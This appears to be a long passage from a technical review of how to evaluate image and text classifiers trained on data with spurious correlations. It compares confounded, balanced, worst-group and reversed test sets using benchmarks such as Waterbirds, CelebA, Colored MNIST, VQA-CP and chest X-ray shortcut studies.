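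When the prevalence of a disease differs between men and women, the disease label is confounded with sex. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025) studies models that diagnose peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries to the limbs, from images made with light and sound. It describes sex as a legitimate factor in most diagnoses. The models became biased when researchers trained them on data with an unrepresentative difference in prevalence between men and women. This supports testing on the training distribution only where that distribution matches the patients the clinic will see. The paper suggests that future work might supply the patient's sex as an explicit input, so that the model does not have to infer it from the image.

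An older experiment shows how much of a medical score can come from context. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. They tested it on ordinary patients and on sets that matched patients with fractures to similar patients without them. The scores are again AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance.

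| Test set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary patients | 0.78 |
| Matched by age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched by all patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched by patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The hospital variables included the scanner model and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. A model given only the hospital variables, and no image, scored 0.89. On fully matched patients, the image model did no better than chance, so it was apparently recognising the circumstances of the X-ray and not the fracture. Someone who had balanced only age and sex would have concluded that the image model was sound.

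Badgeley and colleagues treat this as a failure only in some settings. They write that a model working alone can benefit from such context, whether or not anyone knows about it. But a radiologist who receives the model's score already knows the patient's age and history, and may count the same evidence twice. They simulated this by combining the image model's score with patient data as if the two were independent. This gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

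The loss is small, but it shows that a persistent correlation is not enough to justify the confounded test. The radiologist sees the same kind of patients as those in the training data, so the correlation persists. But they need the model to provide the information that the X-ray adds to what they already know, and the matched test comes closer to measuring that. For the confounded test to be justified, the people using the model must also lack the context that it relies on.

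A good score doesn't always come mainly from context. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on another team's hip-fracture model, which scored 0.99 on both random and matched patients, though they had fewer variables to match on in that case.

Several writers on medical AI want models that fit one hospital well. *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) argues that demanding models that work everywhere can lead people to overlook systems that would be useful in patient care. Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022) quotes Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, who calls that demand "a bit misplaced". *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare* (2023) recommends tools that hospitals can easily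 retrain for their own patients, on the grounds that more general tools are less precise. The obvious way to test such a tool is on held-out patients from the hospital that will use it.

Testing on the training distribution can miss failures that appear when the tool moves to another hospital or its own hospital changes. *Machine Learning in Health Care*, a 2019 review, mentions a model for *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection, at two academic medical centres. Some of the strongest risk factors at one centre were protective at the other. A correlation can therefore reverse between two real hospitals, and a test at the first would not reveal the reversal.

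*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (2026) measures the effect of such changes by comparing two disease classifiers, one trained on data with a correlation of −0.5 between the scanning device and the patient's health, and the other on data with no correlation. If patients are evenly split by device and by health, a correlation of that size means an aligned share of only 75%. The first classifier did well only on test data that preserved or strengthened the correlation, while the second was stable across all the test sets.

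### Relearning the correlation in use

If a correlation may change, a developer can also try to measure it after release. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes a way to do this without new labels. Its main example uses coloured digits. The shape gives the right class 75% of the time in every setting, while the colour is more informative but less stable. A shape-only model is reliable, but it gives up accuracy wherever colour is informative. The method uses the shape-only predictions as provisional labels for new pictures to estimate how colour relates to class in the new setting.

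Provisional labels contain errors, but their effect can be calculated. In the bird example, the bird's features are right 85% of the time and the background is right in a share q of pictures. The two clues agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.85q + 0.15(1 − q) = 0.15 + 0.7q

A developer can work out q without any labels by counting how often the clues agree in new pictures. If they agree in 81.5% of the pictures, q is 95%. If they agree in 74.5%, q is 85%, the break-even value. If they agree in 18.5%, q is 5%, so the background is nearly always wrong, and a model that predicts the opposite of what the background suggests is right 95% of the time.

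The background carries no information when q is 50%, and it becomes more useful as q moves away from 50% in either direction. A model therefore gets no credit on a 50:50 test for being able to adapt. However, the method requires that the two clues be independent given the label, and that the bird's features be as reliable in the new setting as in the old one. The dengue researchers failed to estimate prevalence without diagnoses, which suggests that this kind of inference can be hard with real data.

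In *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, Shen and Zhao (2025) state the general rule that when validation data differ from the data in use, a developer choosing a model should weight each validation example by how common such examples are in use relative to the validation set. Suppose the ratio of aligned to conflicting pictures is 95:5 in the validation set, and the developer expects 80:20 in use. Each aligned picture gets a weight of 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, and each conflicting picture gets 0.20/0.05, or 4.

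### What "average accuracy" means in Waterbirds papers

Sagawa and colleagues used the same kind of weighting in the opposite direction. They weighted results from a balanced test set by the training proportions, so their "average accuracy" estimates performance on 95:5 data. This gives a score for the training distribution while using more pictures from the rare groups than a test set drawn from that distribution would contain.

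The convention is still in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) defines average accuracy the same way and reports an average of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% for standard training on Waterbirds.

The average of 97.3% must give the worst group less weight than its share of the test pictures. The smallest groups each make up 11% of those pictures, so a model that gets 37.4% of even one group wrong loses at least 4.1 points of plain accuracy and can't score above 95.9% on the whole test set.

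Confusion is likely when a paper compares training methods. Sagawa and colleagues introduced Group DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Shen and Zhao also report results for it. Their average for standard training is probably a plain average over the test pictures, because it is close to the unweighted figures from other papers.

| Average accuracy on Waterbirds | Jo and colleagues | Shen and Zhao |
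|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.3% | 88.25% |
| Group DRO | 92.7% | 92.03% |

Group DRO lowers average accuracy by 4.6 points in the first column and raises it by 3.8 in the second. The two papers also chose their models by different criteria, so the weighting may not explain the whole difference. But the accuracy identity predicts this kind of reversal when a method loses some accuracy on common groups and gains more on rare ones. A reader of only the first column could conclude that robust training makes a model worse on average, without noticing that this average gives conflicting pictures a weight of 5%.

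*The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* (2026) recommends reporting both the raw score and a score adjusted to the conditions of use, along with the assumptions behind the adjustment. In a Waterbirds paper, readers could use the four group accuracies to calculate both averages and the break-even share for any two models.

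## The case for the worst group or a reversed test

The average accuracy on a balanced test can be high even when the model fails on one kind of picture. Some researchers therefore report only the accuracy on the worst group. Others reverse the training correlation in the test set, so that predicting from the background gives wrong answers. Like the defenders of balanced tests, these researchers reject confounded tests, but they think a balanced average doesn't penalize shortcuts enough.

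### What a balanced average can hide

Here are three imaginary classifiers on a bird test with four groups of equal size:

| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "landbird" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

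All three score 50%, so the balanced average doesn't distinguish them. A developer would want to treat the first two differently, because the first needs training that discourages it from using the background, while the second still has to learn something.

A good average score can also hide a failure in one group. When four groups count equally, a model can get every picture in one of them wrong and still average 75%.

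Worst-group accuracy separates the coin-flipper from the other two models, but it doesn't separate the model that uses the background from the one that always answers "landbird". A developer needs the full row of results to tell those two apart.

### The worst mixture is a single group

The main argument for the worst group assumes that the developer doesn't know which mixture of groups the model will be used on. Sagawa and colleagues consider the model's worst possible performance across all mixtures.

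Let a₁ to a₄ be the model's accuracies on the four groups, and q₁ to q₄ the shares of those groups among the pictures in use. The shares are never negative and add up to one. The accuracy identity then has one term per group:

accuracy = q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + q₃a₃ + q₄a₄

Call the lowest of the four accuracies m. Replacing each accuracy in the sum by m can only lower the total, so

accuracy ≥ m(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄) = m

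A model's accuracy over all mixtures of the groups is lowest when the data contain only the worst group, and it then equals m, the accuracy on that group. Sagawa and colleagues state this in terms of loss, as a linear programme. A linear programme always has a best solution at a corner of the permitted region, and the corners here are the mixtures that contain only one group.

Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on a model's expected accuracy for any mixture of the groups. One Waterbirds classifier discussed earlier scored 97.6%, 70.5%, 77.0% and 98.2% on the four groups. Its expected accuracy is 85.8% when the groups are equal in size, and at least 70.5% whatever their proportions.

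The guarantee holds only if the mix of pictures within each group stays the same. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) state this assumption explicitly when they adopt the measure in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. It fails if, for example, the waterbirds on land are mostly gulls in the test set and mostly mallards after release. Jo and colleagues (2025) changed the make-up of the minority groups in this way, for example by altering the mix of species in Waterbirds. A competing method called PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than their method on the original data, but its accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the change.

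The worst case may also be too pessimistic. Sagawa and colleagues reject broader families of test distributions because training for them can produce models suited to implausible situations. Yet their own family includes a distribution in which every picture shows a waterbird on land. A developer who can rule out such extremes can find the worst case over a narrower range. Suppose the share of aligned pictures will be between 30% and 95%, and the same in both classes. Accuracy changes linearly with that share, so it is lowest at one end of the range. For a network like Kumar's, with 98.3% accuracy on aligned pictures and 73.3% on conflicting ones, the worst case is 0.3 × 98.3 + 0.7 × 73.3, or 80.8%.

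A weighted average can't in general give a developer the same protection as worst-group accuracy, even with well-chosen weights. Suppose one model scores 95% on aligned pictures and 55% on conflicting ones, a second scores 55% on aligned pictures and 95% on conflicting ones, and a third scores 70% on both. Whatever the weights, one of the first two averages at least 75%, so the third never has the highest average, even though its worst accuracy is 15 points higher than theirs.

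Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, ordinary training on some mixture of the groups finds the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so such a mixture may not exist for them. In the paper's experiments, giving every group equal weight in training sometimes worked nearly as well as Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss. But on one language task, equal weighting gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, against 77.7% for Group DRO, although the two methods' average accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other.

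### Average and worst-group scores since 2019

That language task is MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The confounder is the presence of a negation word such as "never", which is common in the contradictions because of how crowdworkers wrote them. Sagawa and colleagues also used Waterbirds and CelebA, with blond or dark hair as the CelebA label and gender as the confounder. Standard training gave these results in 2019:

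| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 1,521 entailed pairs with a negation word |

The averages weight groups by their training proportions, so the gaps are mainly evidence against the confounded score. A balanced average would have shown part of the problem. With one CelebA group at 41.1%, the mean over the four groups is at most 85.3%, even if the other three are perfect.

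These networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group. They had fitted the rare examples, but what they learned did not carry over to new ones. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training on Waterbirds after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8%, three and a half points lower than after full training, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

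Group DRO made no difference on CelebA with the usual settings, because a network that already fits every group has almost no loss left to reduce. It worked once the researchers kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy was between 1.4 and 3.5 points lower than with standard training tuned in the same way.

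Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so much of the later work tries to get similar results with fewer group labels. Some methods infer the groups from a small labelled sample. Others train a preliminary model, pick out the examples it gets wrong, and retrain on those, or retrain only the last layer. Jo and colleagues (2026) point out that a preliminary model also does badly on mislabelled examples, so the retraining can concentrate on annotation errors.

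Their method, POTER, needs group labels only for a validation set. It builds a reference set from the validation groups, weighted towards the conflicting ones, and calculates the smallest total change needed to turn the training data into that set. Training examples that increase this total get less weight. They report state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks, including tests where the wrong labels are concentrated in the rare groups.

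Papers in this field now usually report worst-group accuracy as their main result. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses it as the main measure on six image and text benchmarks, and average accuracy as the secondary one.

Worst-group accuracy also differs widely between models that people use without further training. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. In one of its benchmarks, UrbanCars, models classify cars as urban or country types. There are two confounders, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow, which combine with the car type to make eight groups. Three models with between 83% and 85% accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition,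 had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. Larger models were not reliably better. When models differed only in size, the larger one scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower in its worst UrbanCars group.

The 31.2% is below the 50% expected from guessing, so something is biasing that model, but the minimum alone doesn't show what. The surroundings may lead it to the wrong answer, or the wording of the text descriptions may make it favour one type of car everywhere, like the classifier that always predicts "landbird".

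### Two meanings of "fair"

People who defend the balanced or the worst-group score as "fair" may mean that the test is neutral towards the training correlation, as a balanced test is, or that the model is equally accurate for each demographic group. Sagawa and colleagues mention equity and misleading correlations as separate reasons to worry about rare groups, and a model can have either problem without the other.

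Take two imaginary models that classify hair colour, tested on equal numbers of all four groups:

| | Blond women | Dark-haired women | Blond men | Dark-haired men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "blond" for every woman and "dark" for every man | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Ignores gender, but finds men's hair harder to classify | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |

The first model is equally accurate for women and men, at 50% each, even though it uses only gender. The second doesn't follow the correlation, but it makes three times as many mistakes on men as on women. Its accuracy is 80% on both aligned and conflicting pictures, so the balanced average doesn't show the difference between men and women. A balanced average is therefore fair only in the first sense. To check fairness in the second sense, the developer has to calculate accuracy separately for each gender.

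Worst-group accuracy is 0% for the first model and 70% for the second, so it reflects both problems. However, it doesn't require equal accuracy across groups. If the second model improved to 99% on women, its worst-group accuracy would stay at 70% while the gap between groups grew. Many people would call this an improvement, since nobody is worse off.

The alternative is to aim for a small gap between average and worst-group accuracy, as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* does. This gap is informative only alongside the worst-group score, because a developer can also shrink it by making the model worse on the easy groups.

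### A minimum over small groups is noisy

The worst group is often the smallest one, and then the score depends on a few examples. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists 19,962 pictures in the CelebA test set, of which 180 show blond men, so each blond man's picture is worth more than half a point of worst-group accuracy. For standard training on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.2 points for average accuracy and 3.7 points for worst-group accuracy.

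Some published differences are too small to interpret at that level of noise. On CelebA, equal group weights gave a worst-group accuracy of 83.3% and Group DRO gave 88.9%, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.3 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference is only about one and a half times its own standard deviation. The 12.9-point difference on MultiNLI is much more reliable, because both standard deviations are below two points.

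Taking the minimum also biases the score downward. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 85% on each of four groups, and each group has 180 test pictures. Chance will push some of the measured accuracies above 85% and others below, and the lowest, which becomes the score, will average about 82%. With eight groups, as in UrbanCars, it would average about 81%. So a benchmark with more groups produces lower scores even if the model is equally accurate on every group.

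Choosing settings by worst-group validation accuracy makes the problem worse, as happened with the Waterbirds validation set that had 13 waterbirds on land. The CelebA validation data described in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* has 182 blond men, which is more but still few for comparing dozens of settings. Sagawa and colleagues split MultiNLI again so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure. They used 50% of the pairs for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing, whereas the standard split keeps about 90% for training.

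Taking the minimum over groups also requires choosing the groups. For training, a rough choice may be good enough. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. The model still scored 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for a model trained with the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training. But a minimum over 64 groups would be a very noisy test score.

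### Tests that reverse the correlation

A reversed test avoids the minimum by deciding in advance that the conflicting examples matter most.

The best-known example is Colored MNIST. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) divided handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, then switched a random quarter of the labels, so a model that reads every digit perfectly can be right only 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in another, and only 10% in the test set.

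| | Training data | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation tries to learn features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training set. Colour fails this condition because it predicts the label more reliably in the second set than in the first.

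The first row shows a failure that is easier to detect with a reversed test than with a balanced one. The test set is 10:90, so 0.1A + 0.9C = 17.1%. Even if the network is right on every aligned image, C is only 7.9% and its balanced score is at most 54%. On a balanced test, it would look much like a network that had learned nothing. But guessing would give 50% on a two-class task, so a network that scores 17% on the reversed test must be using a feature that now points to the wrong class.

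*Spawrious* gives a practical reason for expecting reversals. Suppose a developer photographs two groups of animals in summer, one in the east of a country and one in the west, and the groups swap places for the winter. Every link between animal and landscape then reverses. The benchmark imitates this with 152,064 generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In the easiest version with groups of backgrounds, the training pictures show bulldogs and dachshunds on dirt or in the jungle, and labradors and corgis on snow or at the beach. The test pictures swap the two pairs of backgrounds, so the correlation between breed pair and background pair goes from +1 to −1.

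A model that uses only the background always names a breed from the wrong pair, so it scores 0%, while random guessing among four breeds scores 25%. A small standard network scored 72.5%, 51.4% and 47.0% on the easy, medium and hard versions, so it had clearly learned something about the dogs. The best of the other training methods reached 83.5%, 60.3% and 58.3%. The difficulty levels need some caution because the benchmark's creators chose the final combinations by checking how well a standard classifier did on them, so the low scores on the hard version are partly a result of that choice.

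Language data usually has no single background to swap, so Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, use a model to find the conflicting examples. They remove these from the training data, which makes it more biased, and test only on conflicting examples. Extending Schwartz's earlier objection to balancing, they argue that if nobody can remove every misleading pattern from a training set, partial balancing only hides the remaining ones and makes it harder to see how models handle them.

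One of their three ways to identify conflicting examples is to cluster similar texts. Any example without its cluster's most common label counts as conflicting. They tried this on MultiNLI and on QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates. The scores below are for RoBERTa, a large language model, on the conflicting test examples.

| Training data | MultiNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 71.9% | 73.5% |
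| Random subset, same size as the biased one | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| Biased examples only | 50.5% | 31.3% |

The second row rules out the smaller training set as the explanation. QQP has two possible answers, so 31.3% is again well below what guessing would score. Models given the same kind of training still scored about 88% on the original test sets for both tasks.

The other two ways of finding conflicting examples select those on which a model has low confidence throughout training. Jo and colleagues' warning about wrong labels seems to apply here too, because an example may be hard because it is mislabeled, and selecting hard examples for a test set will also select such mistakes. The difference between two models' scores on the same test set is then more trustworthy than either score. Reif and Schwartz present their splits as an addition to a dataset's main test set and advise against deliberately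 collecting biased data.

### Three tests of the same X-ray models

In *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) compared all three kinds of test. They trained models to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The confounder was the patient's sex, and 95% of the training images were aligned. They tested each model on held-out images with the same correlation, on balanced images, and on images with the correlation reversed to 5:95. The scores are AUROCs in percent, averaged over five training runs, and 50 is chance.

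| Training method | Same correlation | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.5 | 80.5 | 45.8 |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 98.3 | 83.0 | 53.4 |
| Adversarial classifier | 95.5 | 84.9 | 67.4 |
| Repeating rare combinations | not reported | 90.0 | 79.8 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 93.8 | 92.4 | 87.7 |

The two penalties discourage the network from using related information to predict disease and sex, but they measure the relation differently. The adversarial method trains the network so that a second classifier can't recover the patient's sex from the network's internal representation.

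A developer who chose by the first column would pick the unprotected model. On the reversed test, that model did slightly worse than chance at ranking sick patients above healthy ones. The five methods rank in the same order on the balanced and reversed tests, but the gap between best and worst is 42 points on the reversed test and 12 on the balanced one. The balanced test would have been enough just to rank these methods. The reversed test makes the differences easier to see, and its extreme score for the unprotected model is harder to dismiss.

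The balanced and reversed tests did not fully agree in the study's other experiment, which used handwritten digits with thin or thick strokes as the confounder. The adversarial method had the best balanced accuracy, 92.5% against 91.6% for the mutual-information penalty, but the penalty scored higher on the reversed test, 94.2% against 89.7%. Because these scores are accuracies, the accuracy identity applies, and the balanced score minus the reversed (5:95) score is 0.45(A − C). The adversarial model was therefore about six points more accurate on aligned digits than on conflicting ones, and the penalised model had a gap of about the same size in the other direction. Both were about equally far from treating the two kinds of digit alike, but the reversed test gave a higher score to the model that erred in the opposite direction from the training correlation.

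### Learning to do the opposite

In an extreme case, a model could answer "landbird" whenever it sees water and "waterbird" whenever it sees land. It gets every aligned picture wrong and every conflicting picture right, so A = 0 and C = 1:

- On a 5:95 test, it scores 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 95%.
- On a balanced test, it scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 50%.

A model that predicts the opposite of what the background suggests depends on the background as much as the ordinary shortcut does, and it ignores the bird. The reversed test rewards this model just as the confounded test rewards the ordinary shortcut, so a developer who tunes a model on a 5:95 score will accept large losses on ordinary pictures. In Colored MNIST, a rule that predicts the opposite of what the colour suggests would score 90% on the reversed test, 15 points above the best possible score from reading the digits.

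Worst-group accuracy is harder to inflate in this way. The contrary model gets every example wrong in two of the four groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%, the same as for the ordinary shortcut.

Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found this problem in VQA-CP, then the standard reversed benchmark for answering questions about images. Its makers sorted the questions into 65 types by their opening words, then put different answers to each type into the training and test sets. If "yes" is the usual answer to questions beginning "Is there a" in the training set, "no" is the usual answer in the test set. They did this to penalise models that guess from the question without using the image.

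Teney and colleagues showed how to score well without looking at the image or understanding the question. Their program counts how often each answer occurs with each question type in training. It then picks answers at random, inverting those frequencies so that rarer answers are more likely. They compared it with the same program without the inversion and with an ordinary trained network. The scores below are for yes/no questions.

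| | Held-out training questions | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers at training frequencies | 70.1% | 25.9% |
| Random answers, frequencies inverted | 55.4% | 83.3% |
| Trained network | 79.5% | 43.0% |
| Trained network, top answer forbidden | 44.1% | 82.4% |

The best published method in their comparison scored 72.8% on these questions in the reversed test, ten points less than the inverted guesser. For the last row, they made the trained network give its second choice every time, which nearly doubled its score.

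The trick works because there are few plausible answers. On questions whose answer is neither a number nor yes or no, the inverted guesser scored 0.02%. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend focusing on those questions, where a model is much less likely to succeed by accident.

They argue that ordinary practice leads toward such a guesser, though they don't accuse other researchers of building one. VQA-CP had no official validation set, so many teams chose their settings on the test set, which rewards any setting that happens to invert the training answers. They demonstrated this with their own training penalty. Strengthening it raised the total score on the reversed test from 51.2% to 55.4% but lowered the score on held-out training questions from 59.3% to 54.2%. Accuracy on the harder questions fell on both sets.

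Most teams didn't notice such losses because they measured ordinary performance only after retraining the model on a version of the dataset with more evenly balanced answers. After that retraining, the inverted guesser scored 64.1% on yes/no questions and the plain one 65.6%, so the inversion made little difference. Teney and colleagues ask researchers to hold out 8,000 of the training questions and test the same trained model on both those and the reversed test. For future benchmarks, they suggest several test sets, ranging from the training correlation to an extreme shift, and counting a model as better only if it improves across the range.

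## Does the biased score predict the balanced one?

Randomly splitting confounded data produces a confounded test set, while building a balanced one takes extra work. A developer who only wants to pick the best of several models could skip that work if the model with the highest confounded score usually had the highest balanced score too, even though the scores would still differ. Researchers have found cases where the same model scores highest on both tests, and others where the two tests rank the models in opposite orders.

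### When the two tests disagree

Suppose a developer changes a bird classifier so that it becomes more accurate on aligned pictures and less accurate on conflicting ones. The 95:5 test has nineteen times as many aligned pictures as conflicting ones, so its score rises while the balanced score falls if the loss in accuracy on conflicting pictures is between one and nineteen times the gain on aligned ones. If the classifier improves on both kinds of picture, its score rises on any mixture of them.

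For a test set with aligned share q, the lower limit is q/(1 − q):

| Aligned share of the test set | It disagrees with the 95:5 test if each point gained on aligned pictures costs |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 19 points on conflicting pictures |
| 80% | 4 to 19 points |
| 50% | 1 to 19 points |
| 5% | 0.05 to 19 points |

Whatever a model has learned, its score on a test set that differs only slightly from the training data will nearly always be close to its score on the confounded test.

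How often the 95:5 and 50:50 tests disagree depends on how the candidate models differ. A model that recognises the bird in a share r of pictures and follows the background in the rest gets every aligned picture right and a share r of the conflicting ones. It therefore scores (95 + 5r)% on the 95:5 test and (50 + 50r)% on the balanced test. The last model in the table instead guesses when it can't recognise the bird.

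| Model | 95:5 test | 50:50 test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises 50% of birds, otherwise follows the background | 97.5% | 75% |
| Recognises 70% of birds, otherwise follows the background | 98.5% | 85% |
| Recognises 90% of birds, otherwise follows the background | 99.5% | 95% |
| Recognises 80% of birds, otherwise guesses | 90% | 90% |

The three models that follow the background rank in the same order on both tests, but the model that guesses ranks last on the 95:5 test and second on the balanced one. Even among the first three, the 95:5 score is hard to interpret because one point on it corresponds to ten on the balanced test. With 1,000 test pictures, a score near 98.5% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, or about four points of balanced accuracy.

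The confounded test ranks models well if they use the background to the same extent and differ in how well they recognise birds. It can rank them badly if they differ in how much they use the background, which is likely when some were trained with methods meant to discourage this. In the chest X-ray comparison by Müller and colleagues, four training methods have both a confounded and a balanced score, and the two scores rank them in exactly opposite orders.

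### Confounders that do no harm

A model may also make no use of a confounder, and then the two tests give about the same score. For example, Nam and colleagues trained networks on images in which digit and colour matched 99% of the time. The correlation roughly halved the accuracy of their digit-naming network but hardly lowered that of their colour-naming network.

The likely reason is that colour is easier to learn than shape. Once a network trained to name colours can recognise them, it gets every training image right, including the conflicting ones, so learning shape would not improve its training accuracy. A network trained to name digits can get 99% of its training images right from colour before it has learned much about shape. Learning shape would help with the other 1%, but a large network can also memorise those images one by one. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study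 on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, use the term "simplicity bias" for this tendency to learn simple features when several would help.

The reliability of each feature also matters. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) varied this in Colored MNIST, the two-class task with red and green digits. Test accuracy dropped markedly once colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, and rose once colour became the weaker predictor.

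In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) looked for harmful correlations in COCO, a large collection of ordinary photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. For each of 13 pairs of objects, they trained networks to detect one object, with the other as the confounder. Every training set had 2,000 photographs, with each object in half of them, but they varied how often the two appeared together. They measured accuracy on balanced data. For 5 of the 13 pairs, the networks lost little or no balanced accuracy as the aligned share approached 100%. For the other eight, accuracy fell as the correlation became stronger, whether it was positive or negative.

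Plumb and colleagues dropped the five harmless pairs and compared methods for repairing models on the remaining eight. That makes sense for comparing repairs, but it means the benchmark can't measure how often a strong correlation does harm.

The five pairs are good evidence that the choice of test can make little difference, but the researchers could identify them only by measuring balanced accuracy. All 13 pairs went through the same range of correlations, so a developer who knew only the training proportions could not have told which five were harmless. The networks were also pretrained on a large general collection of images, which may have made some of the intended objects easy to recognise. Networks trained from scratch might do worse.

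A model can also rely on a feature that has no correlation with the label. In the full COCO collection, Plumb and colleagues covered up one object in pictures that contained two and counted how often the network changed its answer about the other. They found 29 pairs where the answer changed at least 40% of the time. One was toothbrushes and people, although people appear in 54% of the pictures with toothbrushes and in 54% of all pictures. Because the label and confounder are already almost independent, a balanced test set has nearly the same proportions as ordinary data and gives nearly the same score, even though the network relies on people to recognize toothbrushes. To detect this reliance, a developer has to compare the network's accuracy on pictures with and without people.

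The researchers also ran two smaller experiments, with different results. In one, the network had to tell runways from streets, with airplanes as the confounder. In the other, it had to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, with a brightly coloured sticker as the confounder. SPIRE is the researchers' own method, which edits training pictures to weaken the correlation, and feature splitting is an older method. The scores are average precision on a scale of 0 to 100, and they are higher when a model ranks positive examples above negative ones.

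| Training method | Runways, original data | Runways, balanced | Lesions, original data | Lesions, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.0 | 48.9 | 78.3 | 71.0 |
| Feature splitting | 93.7 | 47.8 | 70.7 | 68.0 |
| SPIRE | 92.8 | 83.2 | 78.8 | 76.4 |

A developer who compared the runway models on the original data would choose standard training, which scores 34 points lower than SPIRE on balanced data. For the lesions, both tests favour SPIRE, but that agreement is weak evidence because SPIRE's half-point lead on the original data is much smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers also had to use edited images in the balanced lesion test because too few malignant lesions had stickers.

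### Accuracy on the line

Researchers often test models on data from a new source, such as another hospital or another style of drawing. When they plot each model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on data like the training set, the points often fall close to a rising line. This pattern, called "accuracy on the line", is the main general reason to think that an ordinary test is enough. A model whose score depends on a shortcut should do worse when the shortcut stops working, so many people take the line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

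Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, reported a result that seems to support this view. They built DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets for testing models on data from sources they were not trained on. Standard training, carefully carried out, did as well across all the datasets as the best of the methods proposed for handling such data.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that most of the datasets lack the kind of change that would hurt a model that uses a shortcut, so that model keeps its advantage. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a change in the data to reveal a model's reliance on a misleading feature, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold.

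*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper by Salaudeen et al., describes one such condition in words. The correlation between label and confounder must reverse in the test data, or the confounder's signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. In the bird example, a 5:95 test meets the condition by reversing the correlation. A balanced test presumably meets it too, because it removes the background's signal altogether. A 90:10 test probably doesn't, since its score and the 95:5 score move in opposite directions only for changes that lose between 9 and 19 points on conflicting pictures for each point gained on aligned ones.

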